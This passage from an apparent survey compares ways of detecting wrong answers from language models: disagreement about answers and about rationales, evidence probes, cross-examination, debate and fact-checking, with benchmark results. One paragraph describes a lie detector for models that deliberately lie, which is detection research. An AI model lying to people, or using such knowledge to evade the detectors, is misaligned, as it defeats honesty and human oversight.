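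The combined score beat the first-round answers by only 0.015 on MedQA and 0.001 on MMLU-Pro. The rationale features seem to account for most of the gain on MedQA. Removing them lowered the score to 0.682, while removing any other group of features left it the same or slightly higher. The results for other models were mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score beat the first-round answers on MedQA by 0.825 to 0.790. With HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, the first-round answers did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, by 0.707 to 0.701.

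Unanimous errors become more common as questions get harder. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, the eight samples from Qwen3-8B agreed from the start on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those shared answers were wrong.

### Challenging a unanimous answer with evidence

Wang and colleagues had more success with a *counter-evidence probe*, which tests whether a unanimous answer survives a challenge:

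1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the shared answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
3. The model answers eight more times with the documents in view. The prompt tells it to take the challenge seriously, but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

The *keep rate* is the share of new replies that keep the original answer, and a low rate suggests the answer may be wrong. An answer flips when it no longer wins the vote among the new replies. Across the three medical benchmarks, 14.0% to 26.5% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct answers.

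On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers flipped when challenged, as did about 27 of the 646 correct ones. About a third of the answers that flipped were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. A flip is therefore a useful warning, but 86 of the 100 wrong answers did not flip.

The keep rate also reflects changes in a few of the replies, so it can rank answers that did not flip. Its AUROC was 0.642 on MedQA, 0.638 on MMLU-Pro and 0.729 on MedMCQA. Adding the rationale score raised the AUROC to 0.685 on MedQA and 0.688 on MMLU-Pro, so comparing rationales seems to provide some information that the probe does not. Also adding the probability of the words in the replies raised the AUROC to 0.730.

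The answers might have changed just because the prompt challenged them. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the MedQA test with parts of the probe changed:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge and relevant documents | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge and documents for other questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
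| Neutral instruction and relevant documents | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents, and not the challenge in the prompt, caused nearly all the changes.

In one case, the probe caught an error that comparing reasons would probably have missed. A patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight samples named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the most likely cause, and all eight rationales wrongly treated the infection as one caught outside hospital, ignoring the week on the ward. The probe's queries were about pneumonia caught in hospital, and with the retrieved documents in view, all eight new replies gave the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The eight rationales also matched in the paper's example of a correct answer that survived the probe, so comparing reasons would not have distinguished the two cases.

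Some models change their answers more easily than others when probed. Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones. The probe is also slow. On MedQA, it took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds to generate the original answers.

### Limiting the error rate

A hospital that uses such scores also needs a cut-off for deciding which answers to accept. Wang and colleagues chose theirs with *Learn-then-Test*, a statistical method that limits the error rate among accepted answers. For unanimous votes, they put the keep rate and the rationale score on the same scale and added them together. They then used half of the questions to choose a cut-off and the other half to test it.

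The method tries 20 cut-offs, which accept between 5% and 100% of the questions. For each one it counts the accepted questions, *n*, and the errors among them, *E*. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the chosen limit, α:

*p* = Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *E*],

where Bin(*n*, α) is the number of errors in *n* answers that each have a probability α of being wrong. A cut-off passes if *p* is no more than 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. Dividing by 40 allows for testing 20 cut-offs on two groups of questions: those with unanimous votes, and those on which the samples disagreed at first and later converged. The system uses the passing cut-off that accepts the most answers, and abstains on questions where the samples never converge.

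Suppose the limit on the error rate is 15% and a cut-off accepts 200 questions. The cut-off passes only if 15 or fewer of those answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 7.5%. With 20 errors, the observed rate would be 10%, which is below the limit, but the cut-off would still fail. If the true rate were 15%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 20 or fewer errors, which is more than the method allows.

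With this limit of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of the answers it gave were wrong. This limit is a weak test of the score, because accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of only 13.4%. The system could meet a stricter limit of 10% only after Wang and colleagues used more questions to choose the cut-off, and it then answered just 21.9% of the unanimous questions.

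The limit holds with 95% confidence if future questions come from the same distribution as those used to choose the cut-off. It would hold even if the rationales were uninformative, because a poor score only reduces the number of accepted answers. The limit applies only to the average over all specialties. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, although the test included only 42 unanimous questions from that specialty.

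### Scoring each explanation separately

Rationales can also help to detect errors without any comparison between them. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sampled five explanations from one model for each question and measured how strongly each supported the answer. Their confidence in an answer *a* to a question *q* is

confidence(*a*) = Σ (*ρ*ₙ / Σ*ρ*) × *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*ₙ).

Here *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*ₙ) is the probability that the model gives to answer *a* to question *q* after reading explanation *e*ₙ. The weight *ρ*ₙ is the model's estimate of how likely the explanation is to follow from the question. Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the answer's probabilities after reading them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The confidence is (0.81 + 0.48 + 0.01) / 1.6, or about 0.81. With equal weights it would be 0.6, because the implausible third explanation would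 count as much as the others.

The method uses weights because a model can write a bad explanation as fluently as a good one. When Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 Turbo explain both correct and incorrect answers, the words in both sets of explanations were about equally probable. Estimates of whether an explanation follows from the question were more useful, because they were distinctly low for some of the explanations of incorrect answers.

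On five sets of multiple-choice questions, covering common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine, law and physics, this method had a higher average AUROC than agreement among five sampled answers. The difference was small for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.802 against 0.789) and larger for GPT-4 Turbo (0.859 against 0.801).

Most of this gain seems to come from measuring answers more finely, and little from judging the explanations. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, weighting the sampled votes by the quality of their explanations gave an average AUROC of 0.767, below plain agreement. Using the answer probabilities with equal weights gave 0.805, and weighting them by explanation quality raised this only to 0.811. The probabilities help because they can differ even when the votes are the same. Two samples might both choose option B, but B might have a probability of 95% given one explanation and only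 55% given the other. The method can therefore rank unanimous answers in principle, but it doesn't measure whether their explanations contradict one another.

### Predicting human disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak compared both kinds of disagreement directly, but as predictors of disagreement between people. In their later moderation study, with GPT-5.4-Nano in five roles, the aim was to identify the quarter of the 1,000 items on which human annotators disagreed most:

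| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by one agent | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten samples of one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split between the five roles' decisions | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Dissimilarity of the five roles' rationales | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four states based on decisions and rationales | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.40. Disagreement about rationales detected errors slightly better than disagreement about decisions, but an AUROC difference of 0.02 could easily be chance with 1,000 items. Combining the two signals into four states worked better than using either alone, and came close to a classifier that needed labelled examples.

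Combining them helped only when the agents had different roles. With five identical prompts, the F1 of the four states fell to 0.50, 0.01 below that of rationale dissimilarity alone. Wawer and Chudziak also repeated the main test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, and the four states again beat rationale dissimilarity, by 0.07 and 0.09. Each panel still consisted of one model in five roles, so the study did not test disagreement between different models.

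The average human disagreement in each of the four states, on a scale from 0 to 1, bears on whether a mismatch of reasons is a warning:

| | Similar rationales | Dissimilar rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions agree | 0.59 (41 items) | 0.34 (197 items) |
| Decisions disagree | 0.81 (127 items) | 0.73 (635 items) |

People disagreed least about the items on which the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak found the same pattern in the earlier study of 600 items, where human disagreement averaged 0.35 when agents agreed with dissimilar rationales and 0.64 when they agreed with similar ones, although only 24 items were in the group with similar rationales. This is evidence against treating different reasons for the same answer as a warning, at least when the goal is to predict human disagreement. A likely explanation is that the roles have different priorities,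 so an item is probably clear-cut if a defender of free expression and a reviewer focused on harm make the same decision about it.

The averages are also hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.68 for rationale dissimilarity, which means that the most contested items tended to have less similar rationales. Yet in both rows of the table, people disagreed more about the items with similar rationales. Both results can be true if human disagreement doesn't rise steadily as rationales become less similar, in which case ranking items by dissimilarity would put some of them in the wrong order.

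### Agreement and faithfulness as targets

Tajik and colleagues used two personas of one model to test whether similar reasons go with matching labels. They did not test whether comparing either one detects errors. They found a correlation of 0.54, which suggests, if anything, that the two signals overlap, so a detector that already compares labels would gain less from comparing reasons than if the signals were unrelated.

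In 23% of the pairs, the personas chose the same label for reasons that the software classed as different. Two people read a sample of these cases, and many of the differences were harmless. Sometimes one persona went through every label while the other discussed only the one it chose, or one cited the definition of a label and the other cited the transcript. The personas also gave different but compatible reasons. For example, one called a tutor's remark feedback because it confirmed an answer, and the other because it clarified a step. A detector that treated all these mismatches as signs of error would produce many false alarms.

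Comparing reasoning in more detail does not necessarily solve this problem. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, had each of five models break its reasoning into smaller questions and answers, then link them in a graph. For each question, they collected ten graphs from the same model and calculated how much editing it would take to turn one into another, based on both the meaning of the steps and the links between them. Their uncertainty score is the variance of these edit distances. This is an odd choice, because ten explanations that all differed from one another by the same large amount would score zero.

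Da and colleagues tested whether the score tracked faithfulness, measured by how much the answer depended on the full reasoning, rather than whether it detected wrong answers. More faithful explanations should have lower uncertainty, so a good score should correlate negatively with faithfulness. On GSM8K, the correlation ranged from −0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B to +0.12 for Phi-4. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it ranged from −0.29 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to +0.01 for Phi-4. Another measure of how much explanations differ, the distance between their embeddings, had the opposite correlation with faithfulness for the same DeepSeek model on BoolQ, at +0.56.

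### Rationales from separately trained models

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, four models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled teachers' remarks in maths lessons with teaching moves, such as restating what a student said or asking for an explanation, and wrote a short rationale for each label. Trained maths educators had already labelled the same remarks, so the researchers could tell which of the models' labels were wrong.

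Ahtisham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the words in a single rationale whether its label was correct. They did not compare the models' rationales with one another. They used 24,190 examples for training and 6,110 for testing, and no lesson appeared in both sets. The classifier was right 81.1% of the time, with an F1 of 0.83. The published scores imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 54% of the time.

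It is less clear how many wrong labels the classifier caught, because Ahtisham and colleagues describe its 85.4% recall in one place as the share of incorrect labels it found and in another as the share of correct labels it kept. If the second description is right, their figures imply that the classifier caught about 76% of the wrong labels. The models wrote rationales only when they labeled a teaching move as present, so the method can't find moves that they missed.

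Rationales for wrong labels used more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", more words such as "think" and "realize", and fewer causal words, such as "because". They were also longer for most labels. These patterns do not always reflect doubt about the label. One wrong rationale from Gemini 2.5 Pro describes a teacher explaining that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. Ahtisham and colleagues treat this as a sign of uncertainty, but "might" is part of the teacher's explanation and does not show that the model doubted its label.

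The classifier may also have learned which labels the models often get wrong, because a rationale usually reveals the label it supports and some labels are much harder than others. Classifiers trained on one label at a time had an F1 of 0.86 for requests for precise language, but only 0.48 for requests for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to respond to one another's ideas. Comparing the overall result with that of a classifier that saw only the label would show how much the rest of the rationale adds.

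Errors were easier to detect in GPT-5 and o3, where the F1 was above 0.85, than in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where it was about 0.75. Claude's rationales for right and wrong labels may have been more alike. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that detection could become harder as models write more fluently.

None of these studies compares disagreement about answers with disagreement about reasons between separately trained models on labelled errors. The classroom data could support such a test, because they include labels and rationales from four models and labels from experts. A researcher could rank one model's labels by how many of the other three models disagree, then rank them again by how much its rationale conflicts with theirs, and count the wrong labels in the top 10% of each list. Remarks that all four models labelled the same way would be especially informative, because only the rationales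 could separate the right labels from the wrong ones.

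## Cross-examination and debate between models

Most of the methods described so far compare finished replies. If a rationale leaves out the false belief behind an answer, comparing it with other rationales won't reveal that belief, but a question might. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders agree to accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree in her garden. Daniel questions them separately and asks which tree it was, a detail they hadn't agreed on. One says a mastic tree and the other an oak, so the court frees Susanna and condemns the elders.

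Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this idea on pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only claimed to have. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with questions a liar would expect. The interviewer then asked less predictable questions about where things were and when they happened, and had each person draw the layout of the restaurant. The liars' accounts matched each other less well than the truth tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. Comparing those answers classified up to 80% of people correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

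Unexpected questions may help mainly when there are two accounts to compare. In *detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, interviewers questioned people individually about their plans. The liars were hiding a plan to install a virus on a network computer. The unexpected questions produced longer answers, but the liars' answers were no less plausible or detailed than the truth tellers'.

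Two language models that have both learned a common misconception will repeat it, like witnesses who agreed on a story in advance, but they may differ on details that people write about less often. Unlike a lying witness, a mistaken model usually doesn't know the truth. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector for models that do lie. After a possible lie, the detector asks the same set of yes-or-no questions, whatever the possible lie was about, and resets the conversation each time so that one reply can't influence the next. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of a lie from the pattern of replies. This method relies on models behaving differently after lying, so it may not work for honest mistakes.

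### How one model cross-examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, adapted cross-examination to factual errors. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, looks for inconsistencies:

1. The examinee answers a question in the form of a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera".
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, such as who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera is associated with marriage.
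3. The examinee answers them. In this case it names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage.
4. The examiner can ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
5. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it does neither, which happened for 9% to 15% of claims, the software counts the claim as rejected.

The examinee doesn't have to give its reasons at the start, because the examiner's questions ask for them. All the evidence comes from the examinee's own statements, so the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists cross-examination as a self-checking method.

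In two of the three tests, the examiner and examinee were the same model, either GPT-3 or the 2023 version of ChatGPT, with different prompts. In the third, ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a separately trained model. Each test used 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for detecting LLaMA-7B's false claims. The first row is calculated from the share of LLaMA-7B's claims that were false.

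| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | 63.1 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Ask the model if it is sure | 46.9 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 64.0 | 68.4 | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| One cross-examination | 73.0 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 78.8 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

Cross-examination beat the other detectors on all four datasets. But flagging every claim would have had a higher F1 on Natural Questions and PopQA, where LLaMA-7B was wrong 66% and 75% of the time. Cross-examination was still informative on PopQA, since 88% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 75% of all claims. The result is more convincing for ChatGPT, which was right more often. When ChatGPT examined its own claims three times, the F1 was between 79.1 and 85.4. The best baseline, telling it to reply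 "I don't know" when unsure, scored between 50.7 and 65.2, and flagging everything would have scored at most 70.5.

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the follow-up questions. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, they report that F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without follow-ups. However, the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so nearly all of the difference may come from voting.

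### What questions expose and how they fail

A finished rationale commits a model only to the statements in that rationale. If the three atropine rationales had said only that the drug speeds up the heart, they would have matched. Asking each model separately which receptor the drug acts on would have revealed the incompatible mechanisms.

Omissions are also hard to notice when reading. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for flaws planted in chains of reasoning, and both had more trouble detecting missing premises than contradictions or invented facts.

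*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from a model's own explanation. In one example, a Jewish person at a charity dinner donates items for auction, a Sikh person hands out flyers, and the model must identify who is giving. The model writes that the Jewish person is giving items and the Sikh person is giving information, then chooses the Sikh person. The software breaks this explanation into short statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether donating items is giving, to which a "yes" would contradict the model's choice.

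With the best version of this method, 45% of the attempted follow-up questions got full marks from at least two of three human evaluators, compared with at most 38% when a language model wrote the questions directly. To get full marks, a question had to be able to reveal a contradiction and come with the right expected answer. The evaluation started from only 20 questions, and it measured the quality of the follow-ups, not whether they detected wrong answers.

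A question is useful only if a model would probably answer it differently when its claim is false. Asking who the Greek god of marriage is exposes the error about Hera, but asking whether Hera is associated with marriage does not, because the true answer is "yes" and seems to support the false claim. An examiner that asks mostly leading questions can collect true answers in support of a mistake. The examiner's instructions can also be leading. GPT-3 was instructed to prove the claim wrong, while ChatGPT was instructed to check whether the claim was correct.

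Questioning also fails when the examinee's false claims are consistent with each other. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated this and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the two false statements are consistent because both are true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80% of those in which the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly.

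If the examiner had known the right number of corners, comparing the two models' answers would have exposed the error without any questioning. Cross-examination helps most when the examiner doesn't know the answer and the examinee's beliefs are inconsistent. An examiner that shares the false belief may treat the examinee's replies as confirmation.

Plausible errors are harder to reject than obvious ones. In an experiment from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model had to check wrong answers to 1,929 questions and could then give its own answer. It changed 99% of answers that belonged to a different question, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 75% of plausible ones. It had originally answered most of these questions correctly, so it would probably do worse on questions it couldn't answer itself.

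An examiner can also reject a correct claim. In 45% of the examinations where this happened, the examinee had answered a question wrongly. Longer examinations give the examinee more chances to make a mistake. ChatGPT's examinations averaged seven questions, and if each reply had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 30% of examinations (1 − 0.95⁷) would contain at least one wrong reply.

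A model might also abandon a correct answer just because another model challenges it. In the counter-evidence probe on medical questions, though, a challenge without documents changed none of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers. The risk seems greater in debates, where models see other answers they could adopt.

### Separate questions for newer models

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested a related method on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method compared each model only with itself. The model answered a question directly, then again through a series of smaller questions. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the model had to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. If the two final answers differed, the method flagged the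 direct answer as a possible error.

In one version, the model saw all the smaller questions together. In another, it answered each one in a separate conversation without seeing the original question, so it couldn't adjust its replies to fit an answer it had already chosen. These are the AUROCs for GPT-5.1 on six sets of factual questions:

| Method | Bamboogle | CRAG | FRAMES | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
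|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model if it is sure | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Smaller questions together | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Smaller questions separately | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Flag if unsure or if questions together give a different answer | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On most of the datasets, asking the model smaller questions detected errors better than asking whether it was sure. Asking the smaller questions separately brought no consistent benefit, and did worse than asking them together on four of the six datasets. Smaller questions compared least well with asking whether the model was sure on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often reached the same wrong answer with and without them. Combining the two checks helped on CRAG because the model was sometimes unsure of these repeated wrong answers.

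Madhwal and colleagues also tried a vote among repeated direct answers. Its flags were usually right, but it missed too many errors to be competitive. The researchers checked every breakdown into smaller questions by hand to make sure that correct replies would lead to the correct answer. In everyday use, without this check, a bad breakdown could cause a disagreement even if the direct answer was right.

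The method compares final answers, so it does not directly test for disagreement about reasons. However, the replies to the smaller questions amount to a rationale, which a checker could compare with the reasons the model gave for its direct answer. This might catch some cases in which different facts lead to the same answer.

### Open debate removes contradictions

In a debate, models read each other's replies before answering again. Witnesses in the same position could adjust their stories to remove any conflict, and Wang and Yang found something similar in language models. They used three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, with 500 questions from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench, a harder medical benchmark that includes reasoning steps written by experts. Each copy answered alone, then saw the other two replies and answered again. The scores cover copies that gave the majority answer:

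| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after debate | MedThink-Bench, before debate | MedThink-Bench, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.054 |
| Similarity of reasoning steps | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Questions excluded for lack of a majority | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

Contradictions between the copies fell by almost two-thirds during debate, but their reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the *consistency illusion*. They suggest that the copies deleted disputed statements without replacing them with shared reasons, and sometimes adopted an answer without any argument for it. On MedThink-Bench, the share of the experts' reasoning steps matched in the copies' replies fell from 87.4% to 80.2%, which suggests that debate also removed useful content.

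Debate barely changed accuracy. A vote among three copies that never communicated was right on 83.8% of MedQA questions, compared with 84.2% after debate, and both methods scored 41.5% on MedThink-Bench. So the lack of contradictions was not a sign that the copies had corrected their answers.

The fall in similarity was small, especially on MedQA. CARA, the combined score for similarity and contradiction, fell from 0.895 to 0.892 on MedQA, and the score after debate was not significantly different from the score for copies that never communicated. On MedThink-Bench, CARA fell more clearly, from 0.896 to 0.881. A test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions found a larger drop, of 0.038.

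The fall in contradictions is less certain because of the excluded questions, which were probably harder than average. If every excluded question had counted as completely contradictory, the rates after debate would have been 0.182 on MedQA and 0.188 on MedThink-Bench, higher than the 0.108 and 0.161 for the copies that never communicated. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that debate may have moved some conflict out of the measured sample instead of removing it.

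Wang and Yang also gave the excluded questions very low CARA scores and found that debate still reduced alignment. This doesn't test the claim, since low scores could only make the reduction larger. Trying high scores is a more useful check. To cancel the reduction on MedThink-Bench, the excluded questions would have to average about 0.99 out of 1, which is implausible for questions on which the copies disagreed.

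The number of exclusions seems too high given the accuracy. An accuracy of 84.2% on 500 questions means 421 right answers, but only 424 questions had a majority after debate. Either nearly every majority answer was right, or the software marked some answers right on questions it also counted as having no majority. The second explanation seems more likely, so the 15.2% may overstate how often the copies gave three different answers.

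For error detection, these results favour comparing the replies from before the debate, because debate makes contradictions rarer without making the answers more accurate.

### Requiring claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang tried to fix this with the *Grounded Debate Protocol*, a set of instructions that changes the format of the replies. Each step must contain a *claim*, which is a single statement that could be false, and a *ground*, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the debate, each copy also takes a *stance* on the others' claims by agreeing with, disagreeing with or extending them. It must support any disagreement with a ground of its own, and it may not change its answer just because the others disagree.

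In one example, a patient has a fasting blood glucose of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In an ordinary debate, two agents recommend metformin and refer vaguely to the clinical picture and to each other's reasoning. In a structured debate, an agent claims that the patient has type 2 diabetes and gives a reason that another agent or a doctor can check: two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm the diagnosis.

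After debate, CARA scores were higher with the new structured format than with the ordinary one, at 0.952 against 0.892 on MedQA and 0.953 against 0.881 on MedThink-Bench. Part of this increase comes from the method itself, because a copy that has to respond to the others' claims will repeat their vocabulary, which raises the similarity score even if the copies don't share a line of reasoning. Removing the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text reduced the effect by only 6% to 10%, so they were not the main cause. GPT-4o also rated the structured rationales as slightly better aligned, at 4.86 out of 5 compared with 4.50.

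The copies' reasons became much more similar, but their answers didn't become more accurate. Compared with voting without debate, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower on both benchmarks with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

Structured debate is more promising as a way to keep contradictions visible. The contradiction rate after structured debate was 0.098 on MedQA and 0.127 on MedThink-Bench, compared with 0.035 and 0.054 after ordinary debate. The difference also appears among the 50 least aligned correct answers from each benchmark. After ordinary debate, most of these 100 cases were complementary or differed only in detail, and 3 were contradictory. After structured debate, 27 were contradictory, 7 differed in detail and none were complementary.

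All 100 answers in each group were correct, so these counts can't show whether the format helps detect wrong answers. That would require comparing the contradiction rates for right and wrong majority answers, which Wang and Yang do not report.

### Why debate adds little to voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer an explanation for why debate rarely improves accuracy. They ran debates between five copies of the same small model on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

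| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate, followed by a vote | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Debate beat voting on some benchmarks. With copies of Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 85.7% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 83.0% for voting. Debate also did slightly better on medical questions when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On arithmetic, however, voting was right 99% of the time, while accuracy fell to 67% after three rounds of one kind of debate. A single copy averaged 81% on the same task, which means that many copies must have given up correct answers.

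Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's chance of being right unchanged on average. In their mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the replies in a round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every reply that gave it.

Suppose five identical agents each give the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong answer a weight of 4, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five replies will be right and two wrong. This changes the weights to 9 and 6, and the chance of being right is still 9/15, or 60%. If all five replies happen to be right, the chance rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the gains and losses cancel. In symbols,

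E[*p*ₜ | weights after round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁,

where *p*ₜ is the agent's chance of being right after round *t*. A quantity that behaves like this is called a *martingale*.

Voting improves on the individual agents because their errors partly cancel out. In the example, a vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 67.5% after one round. Accuracy drops because all five have read the same replies and have become more likely to be wrong at the same time.

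The proof assumes that an agent's chance of being right equals the average among the agents it hears from. This holds for identical agents that all see one another's replies. Choi and colleagues extend the result to different agents by tracking a collective measure of belief instead of each agent's own. Their mixed groups consisted of one model in several roles, so they did not run debates between separately trained models.

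A more important assumption is that agents respond only to how many replies gave each answer, so the quality of the arguments makes no difference. The proof therefore can't show that exchanging reasons is useless. If agents were more easily persuaded by arguments for right answers than by arguments for wrong ones, debate would help on average.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a different theory, by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting. In this theory, a reply that strongly fits the correct underlying idea raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the chance of being right also rises if agents give more weight to confident replies, provided that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because at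 least one agent is then more likely to have the right one.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. When they used the answer key to lock in right answers, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose to as much as 83.6%. Without the key, they had agents keep or copy the majority answer. This improved on ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

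## Consistency checks in fact-checking

The models in most debates and votes rely on what they learned in training. An automated fact-checker also searches for evidence, so two fact-checkers can differ in the sources they find and how they interpret them, as well as in their verdicts. Here the verdict is the answer, and the justification, including the evidence it cites, is the rationale.

### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

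The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes three usual steps for checking a long text: split it into individual facts, verify each one against outside knowledge, and combine the results. To verify a claim, the system must find evidence and judge what it shows. Many systems also write a justification.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an error late in this process, on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour those contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a validation rule then changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

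The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its verdict was a good sign of an error. Sending the claim to a person would have been better than replacing one wrong verdict with another. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the validation rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

These rules caused only some of the errors after the search. When the system searched small collections that contained the right evidence, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The model had received all the necessary evidence for 33 of these claims. It did not reach a verdict on 15 of them, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

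Finding evidence is much harder in a realistic collection. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the same system had to search all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) similarly reports that models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with evidence chosen by human annotators than with documents found by a simple search. Two fact-checkers may therefore disagree just because one of them found better evidence.

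### The same verdict on different evidence

Suppose someone claims that a town's bridge opened in 1950, when it opened in 1952. Three fact-checkers call the claim false. One cites council minutes that record the opening in 1952, another cites a newspaper report of the ceremony that year, and the third cites a guidebook that gives the date as 1948. The minutes and the newspaper are complementary evidence. The guidebook contradicts both, although it leads to the same verdict.

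In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) measured how often models and human experts reach a verdict by the same reasoning. They used 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study. For each claim, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B read the study, gave a verdict and explained it. When a model correctly judged a claim false, the researchers split its explanation into lines of reasoning, each about one fallacy, and compared them with an expert's review.

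Only 10% to 19% of the models' lines of reasoning matched the expert's. For one claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalisation, while the model also objected that the claim left out relevant evidence. This second objection was valid. Of all the lines of reasoning that differed from the expert's, between 77% and 85% were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to justify the verdict. A detector that flagged every mismatch would therefore have raised mostly false alarms. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the researchers rechecked the grounding of the lines of reasoning knowing which model had written each one, and the three models themselves judged relevance and sufficiency.

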